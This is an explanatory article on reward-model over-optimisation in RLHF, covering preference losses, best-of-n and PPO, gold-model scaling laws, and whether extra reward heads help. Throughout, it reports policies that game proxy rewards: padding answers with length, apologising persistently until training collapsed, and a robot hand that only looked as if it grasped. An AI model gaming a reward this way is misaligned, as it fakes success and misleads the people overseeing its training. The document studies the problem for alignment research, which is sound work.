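# Over-optimisation of learned reward models, and whether multi-head reward models limit it

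## Reward models and what it means to over-optimise them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score that predicts how favourably people would judge the response. Developers use reward models to train language models towards qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), played a large part in turning raw text predictors into chatbots such as ChatGPT. But the score only approximates human judgement, so if a language model is trained hard enough to raise it, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. This decline is called over-optimisation, though many papers call it reward hacking.

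### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training process into three steps. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model to score well on the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy during the last step. The learned score is the proxy reward, since it stands in for the human judgement the developer cares about.

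The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 preference pairs, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This limits how well any reward model can match their preferences, because a single score can't agree with all of them when they disagree with one another.

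Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element fixed this. It also saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

Preferences can come from hired labellers, website users or language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sources: human labels on long answers to open questions (the WebGPT dataset), upvotes on technical StackExchange answers, and synthetic dialogues in which a language model wrote the worse response after being told to be unhelpful. Some developers have an AI system judge the responses, and the reward model then inherits that system's blind spots (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

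### Backbone, feature vector and head

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the stack produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. A final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that final layer with a much smaller one that has a single output.

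The large part that remains is the backbone. The hidden state at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response, serves as the feature vector. The small new layer is the head. Lambert gives code for the usual version, in which the head is linear:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the feature vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If the feature vector has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, while a typical backbone has billions. Training normally adjusts both the head and the backbone.

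A preference pair records which response won, but it supplies no target score for either one. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, gets round this by converting a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the person's actual choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had chosen the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability assigned to the response the person did not choose, which is 0.31 in the first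 case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same loss, so b cancels out and the training data do not determine the scale's zero point. Developers set it by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A score of 1.2 therefore means little unless one knows what scores zero, and the scores of two reward models cannot be compared without rescaling.

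### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

Researchers commonly express how far optimisation has gone as a KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Write π for the optimised policy, π₀ for its starting point, x for the prompt and y for a response:

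KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], over responses y drawn from π

The value is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that were rare at the start. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is no need to estimate it, because it has a closed form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking responses by score. A response's rank u is the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n responses gives the expression above, provided ties are negligible. The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, which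 is still only about 10 nats.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO then makes tokens that led to more reward than expected more likely, and tokens that led to less reward less likely. To limit the change per round, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction.

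That cap restrains a single round, and over many rounds the policy can still travel a long way. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that PPO maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04. At that setting, if every token in a 100-token response has become roughly 10% more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 10 nats and the response loses 0.4 of its score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* the researchers gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

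### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Quality typically rises before this point. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it.

The Reddit project gave a clear example of over-optimisation, as measured by human judgement. The researchers used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying β so that some policies moved much further than others. They asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers judged them less favourably than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with summaries people liked less.

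Over-optimisation differs from ordinary prediction error because it requires a policy that moves towards the errors that raise its score. The standard reward models of Singhal and colleagues ordered 61.5% of evaluation pairs correctly on WebGPT, 70% on StackExchange and 80% on the synthetic dialogues. They made errors on the remaining pairs before anyone had optimised a policy, and such errors may do little harm if they are scattered. A reward model can be quite accurate on typical responses and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy reaches during optimisation.

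Two common benchmarks measure prediction error. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, across chat, safety and reasoning prompts. RM-Bench does the same for responses that differ subtly in content and vary in style. Both use fixed pairs of responses and do not optimise a policy against the reward model.

Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has really improved at earning proxy reward, but that reward only approximates the intended goal.

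The most familiar way for a policy to raise its reward without writing better answers is to write longer ones. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO on WebGPT lengthened answers from an average of 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO, using buckets 20 tokens wide. Only 2% of the gain remained. The figure was 27% on the synthetic dialogues and 53% on StackExchange, where the starting answers were already near the length limit. They then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the starting policy's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward.

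These win rates came from language models used in place of human judges, and the models may themselves favour longer answers. If the win rates are accurate, the longer answers were somewhat better than the originals. The experiment therefore shows scores rising through length, which much of the literature would call reward hacking, but it does not show the fall in quality that over-optimisation strictly requires. Length also does not always account for most of the improvement. In the Reddit project, controlling for length reduced human preference for the trained policies' summaries by about five percentage points, and people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

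Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised persistently, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, cites earlier work that found the same decline outside text, in diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

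### Adding heads

One proposed remedy is to give the reward model several heads, which are small output layers attached to the same backbone. Each head receives the same feature vector and makes its own prediction. Linear heads are so small that ten of them need almost no compute or memory compared with ten separate reward models. If the backbone is trainable, each head's loss also updates it, which changes the features that the other heads receive.

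Developers give reward models multiple heads for three purposes. They may train several heads on the same preference labels and combine the scores, for instance by taking the mean or the minimum, in the hope that the heads will disagree where the reward model is unreliable. They may add a helper head with its own task, such as predicting response length, to shape the rest of the network during training, and then discard it. Or they may have the heads predict different kinds of human judgement, with a preference head learning from pairs of responses and attribute heads learning from numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proposes a design of this third kind, the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM), which trains a preference head and attribute heads together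 on one backbone.

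## Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Testing whether extra heads limit over-optimisation requires tracking true quality during optimisation. Human judgement is too expensive for this, because quality changes only slightly between measurements, so each measurement would need many labels. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model. It labels the preference pairs that train a smaller reward model, the proxy, and later scores the responses produced by optimising against the proxy.

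This setup simulates the real problem at a smaller scale. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small proxy imitates a powerful gold model much as a large reward model imitates human judgement. Many later studies use the same method, including those that test multi-head reward models.

### The procedure

The 2022 experiment went as follows:

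1. The researchers took the reward model from InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (6B), as the gold model.
2. A starting policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
3. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels.
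4. They optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero.
5. At each level of optimisation they recorded the average proxy score and the average gold score.
6. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled each proxy, because labels that record only a winner carry no information about how confident the gold model was.
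7. They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

The square root makes the horizontal axis behave more like a distance. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so d roughly doubles.

Measuring best-of-n would take many more samples if every value of n needed fresh ones. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022, describes an estimator that reuses one pool of responses for every n. It considers every possible set of n responses from the pool, selects the response with the highest proxy score in each set, and averages the gold scores of the selected responses. Suppose the pool holds four responses whose gold scores, in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs, the response with the highest proxy score is selected in three, the next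 in two, and the next in one. The best-of-2 gold score is therefore (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4)/6 ≈ 0.52. The same method gives 0.43 for n = 1, 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4, so gold reward rises and then falls in this invented example. In general, with N responses in the pool, the one ranked i-th from the bottom by proxy score gets weight C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

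The horizontal axis for best-of-n relies on the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only an upper bound on the true KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper proves that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers can easily meet this condition. But at n = 60,000 it requires every response to have a probability far below one in 3.6 billion, and a two-word answer is unlikely to be that rare.

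### The two fitted curves

For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the measurements for each curve, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves with d, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement.

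Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
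| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or n of about 147. The gain there is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score. It falls to 0.53 at n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n can therefore waste a lot of computation past its peak long before it makes responses worse than they were at the start.

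Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n can, and its peak is harder to locate because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the curve peaks at 7.4 nats. If the true β were 0.35, an eighth lower, the peak would be at 13.1 nats. The same relative error in β would shift the best-of-n peak by only 31%. A stopping point estimated by fitting the curve to the early part of a training run is therefore likely to have a wide margin of error.

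The researchers found both formulas by trying different functional forms rather than deriving them from theory. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. They chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start of training. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. The researchers found no satisfactory fit for the proxy scores, which is awkward for developers because the proxy score is the one they can always see.

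### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so size affected the fitted curve only through β. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

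A recent experiment suggests that increasing the reward model's size still helps when it is already larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict instead of scoring each one. They kept the policy at 4B parameters and varied the reward model from 0.6B to 14B. Among the reward models that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the 14B one produced the policy that the gold model rated highest.

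More data also helped in the 2022 experiment, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

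Gao and colleagues proposed that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for it. If this holds, a developer could choose between reward models without optimising a policy against each. Later results on accuracy, a related measure, are less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. One of Raychev and colleagues' reward models agreed with the gold labels on 79.2% of fixed pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% later, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. A multi-head model's higher accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it resists over-optimisation.

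Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2B policy with a 6B one and found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, and their 8B policy peaked earlier (around step 130) than their 4B policy (around step 320). However, they measured training steps rather than KL, and a larger policy may cover more KL per step.

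In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. Policies trained with a penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL on the same gold curve. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of between 1B and 1.7B parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. The gold score fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Such a plateau falls short of over-optimisation, but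 someone watching only the proxy score could not tell whether the gold score was flat or falling.

### Why KL cannot compare optimisers

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of over-optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO is therefore not necessarily the safer optimiser if its gold score peaks at a larger KL than best-of-n's.

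KL counts every change to the policy, whether or not the change affects quality, so "not all nats are equal", as OpenAI puts it. Suppose a policy learns to open every response with a greeting that used to appear once in 22,000 responses. If nothing else changes, the KL is log 22,000, or about 10 nats. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives about the same KL, but the greeting makes the answers no better. A small change in a policy's behaviour can also affect quality a great deal while adding very little KL.

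Gao and colleagues suggested plotting gold score against proxy score instead. On that plot the two optimisers look much more alike, although PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores and then reaches a higher peak gold score. This works for two optimisers that share one proxy, but scores from two different reward models would need rescaling first. The cleanest way to compare a single-head and a multi-head reward model is to keep the optimiser and its settings the same and examine the whole gold curve for each.

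### How far the preference data can take a policy

The 2022 experiment left a practical question open. It showed that more data helps, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the dataset grew, so it gave no rule for how much optimisation a given dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

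√min(log M, K)

The theory treats the gold reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K candidates, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a particular prompt. The data can therefore identify at most the best of about 2pM responses, which limits the gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies.

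This suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons than for setting its value. Ten times as many comparisons raise the theoretical upper limit on the useful budget by log 10, or 2.3 nats. The researchers constructed a selection procedure to show that such gains are attainable, but it can use only about half of that increase.

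More labelling increases the gain only slightly. If all the data are relevant (p = 1), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6. The data-limited ceiling rises by a factor of √(12.6/10.3) = 1.11, so ten times the labelling gives about 11% more gain. If only 1% of the data are relevant to any one prompt, the same tenfold increase raises the ceiling by about 18%, from a lower starting point.

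To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and smaller ones used fewer prompts, down to 600 comparisons from two prompts. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold gain at any n.

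For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fitted slightly better than √log M when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. On noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that peak gains grow roughly logarithmically with the amount of data, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fitted line also had a free intercept, so the fits do not test the 11% figure directly.

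The theory simplifies by treating rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset. A real reward model generalises to new responses, and in the experiment it had to, because every test prompt was new. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches only about 8 nats of KL, which is less than log M for any dataset above roughly 3,000 comparisons. If p were 1, the KL budget would have limited the gains beyond that size, but the peak gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p is small in practice, or the proxies learn much less from their data than the theory allows. The experiment did not involve training a policy or collecting human labels, so the law remains untested in both settings.

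The ceiling in this theory is the best that anyone could do with the data, and it is flat past a certain budget, whereas the 2022 curves decline. The theory's ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising harder against it never lowers gold reward on average. Real proxies fall short of this ideal, and the gold curve turns down because policies exploit their errors. Within the theory, adding heads that learn from the same comparisons cannot raise the ceiling, but it could make the decline shallower or bring the peak closer to the ceiling. Attribute ratings would add information not included in M.

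### The same curve without an explicit reward model

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, using policies with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the dataset's own. This win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. Many of the runs that moved furthest from the starting policy peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

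The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in win rates than for either formula.

Rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, can produce the same pattern. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

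### What a gold model can hide

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also found this decline with human labellers, so it does not depend on gold models. But a gold model is a learned model with its own errors, which affect where the peak appears in an experiment and how steep the decline looks.

Gold models often disagree with people even on ordinary responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model matched 75.2% of preference labels in validation data. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues matched 79% of labels derived from Reddit votes. Some of the disagreement is noise in the labels. The larger concern is that the experiments rely on the gold model to judge the unusual responses that optimisation produces, while both figures measure agreement only on response pairs from existing datasets.

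In one example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scored a worse answer above the standard one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected the standard answer, "A sponge", and the gold model scored it 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected a sentence that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model scored that 0.55. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of isolated errors like this one, but it does not remove a consistent bias towards, say, answers that sound technical.

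The gold model's consistent preferences distort the measurement most when the proxy shares them. If both models overvalue long answers, a policy can raise both scores by writing longer answers, and the experiment will show less over-optimisation than people would notice. The two models are likely to share preferences because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and often starts from a related language model.

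The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues had this weakness, since its gold model, proxies and policies all came from the Qwen3 family. The gold model gave higher ratings to policies trained against reward models that answered without reasoning first. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line when its gold rating was at its highest. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and chose those from the kind the gold model rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

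Adding a second gold model from another family offers some protection against the errors of the first. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two gold models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, which had a correlation of 0.925. They also compared the average with three language models from other families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. This is better evidence than a single gold model provides, but both gold models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so part of their agreement may come from similar training. As before, the agreement figures describe only fixed pairs.

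Adding more models does not help with human labelling mistakes. Gao and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which human feedback taught a robotic hand only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such labels would reward the same behaviour, and so would every proxy trained to imitate it.

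## Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Choosing responses by their proxy reward favours good responses, but it also favours responses that the reward model overrates, so proxy reward rises more than true quality. This alone does not explain why true quality eventually falls, and whether extra heads can help depends on what else causes the fall.

### Selection on random error

Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus random error, and the error is independent of quality. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero, quality with variance 1 and error with variance 0.5. A response with a high score probably owes it partly to quality and partly to luck. Gao and colleagues show that the two contribute in proportion to their variances:

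expected quality = proxy reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction here is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so if optimisation raises the proxy reward from 0 to 3, quality rises by 2 on average and the remaining 1 is error.

The fraction is the same at every score, so under these assumptions expected quality always rises with proxy reward. More optimisation brings smaller gains in quality than the increase in score, but it never makes the responses worse. Since the gold scores in the 2022 experiment did fall, at least one of the assumptions must be false in practice.

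Dropping independence is enough to produce a decline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which quality again has variance 1. The reward model scores a response exactly if its quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction. To every response in between, it adds normally distributed error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet if one keeps only the responses that score above a threshold, their average quality rises and then falls:

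| Score threshold | None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of responses kept | 0 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The decline occurs because responses with an error above 4 are about 490 times as common as responses with a quality above 4. Almost every response with a very high score is therefore a mediocre one with a lucky error. (The paper gives the limit at extreme thresholds as 0. It is in fact 1, because the responses kept eventually crowd towards the top of the error-prone range, but quality still cannot improve beyond that.)

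### Heavy-tailed error

Error can also cause a decline while remaining independent of quality, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Normal distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, in which the probability falls like 1/x³ for example, are heavy-tailed.

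Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. This policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time but occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. For example, if the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Using a threshold of 100 and a frequency of one in a hundred gives the same gain but requires 0.08 nats, so the policy can stay closer to the starting policy by producing rarer, more extreme responses. If rewards were normally distributed, the KL divergence needed for the same gain would instead grow with the threshold.

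If the enormous scores come from error and quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the starting policy. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does not rule it out, because the policy stays close to the starting policy. They found the same problem when selecting responses above a score threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If both are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, optimisation can raise quality without limit.

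The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. The paper's experiments also suggest that present reward models do not meet the theorem's condition. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7B reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed sequences with higher scores. Even so, they think the declines in the 2022 experiment more likely occurred because error depends on quality.

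### Responses and features the labels did not cover

Such dependence can arise because a reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and optimisation takes the policy beyond them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A reward model can fit that dataset perfectly by rewarding length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the dataset, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect failures like this to be the main cause of the decline in their gold scores.

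A feature such as length can also mislead within the range that the dataset covers. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality until a policy starts padding its answers, which adds length without information. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part may correlate with quality in the training data, but if that correlation changes, optimising the total reward can favour responses that people would reject.

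Errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the response's proxy reward and β is the penalty strength. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, overrating a response by 0.1 makes it about 12 times as likely as it should be relative to an accurately scored one. That factor hardly matters for a response that scores very badly, because the policy almost never produces it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, showing that a proxy that is wrong about high-reward responses can look acceptable at small KL, but its win rate collapses as KL grows. This helps explain why low average prediction error does not guarantee a good policy, a result that *CriticHack* cites from earlier work.

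Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses should reduce the coverage problem. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each round of labelling and training follows the same reinforcement learning curve, and that distances add up across rounds. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds βd log k to the gold gain, where β is one of the curve's coefficients. With the earlier invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, covering the peak distance in two rounds instead of one raises the gain from 1.09 to 1.84. The assumptions must fail for large k, because the gain would otherwise grow without limit.

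Recent reward models still rely on misleading features, though the direction of the bias has sometimes changed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a wordier correct answer and an incorrect answer. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias because their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias. They penalised wordy answers so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

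The same study found that prefacing a correct answer with an expression of uncertainty lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. It also found that when the prompt included a user's incorrect suggestion, the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changes to the inputs that preserved their meaning, or the correct ranking, could push the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance.

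### Where the errors sit inside the network

A reward model can make an error because its head gives a feature the wrong weight, or because its backbone has not represented the difference that matters. Extra heads can help much more with the first kind of error than with the second.

Take a backbone that produces only two features, one for how relevant a response looks and one for how fluent it is. A correct proof and a proof with a sign error might both get the feature vector (0.9, 0.8). A linear head then scores each of them

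0.9w₁ + 0.8w₂ + b

whatever its weights are. Adding ten more heads gives ten more pairs of identical scores. Even a nonlinear head would have to give both proofs the same score, because its input is the same. Only a change to the backbone can separate them.

If the vectors differ slightly, a linear head can separate them, but only with large weights. Suppose the correct proof has the vector (0.91, 0.8) and the other response has (0.9, 0.8). To score the correct proof 1 point higher, the head needs a weight of 100 on relevance, which would also magnify small, meaningless differences in relevance between other responses.

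The Bradley-Terry loss makes such pairs harder to learn. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a linear head's gradient for one pair is

probability assigned to the wrong choice × distance between the two feature vectors

When a reward model scores both responses in a pair equally, it gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The size of the reward head's gradient then depends on the distance between the responses' feature vectors. It is 5 when they are 10 units apart and 0.05 when they are 0.1 apart. Under a smoothness assumption, this distance also limits the update to the backbone. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest feature vectors and the smallest average gradients, although a single mistake can decide which response is correct. Weighting each pair inversely to its distance improved results on the reasoning category by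 over 5%, which suggests that at least some of the reasoning errors came from weak training signals rather than missing information.

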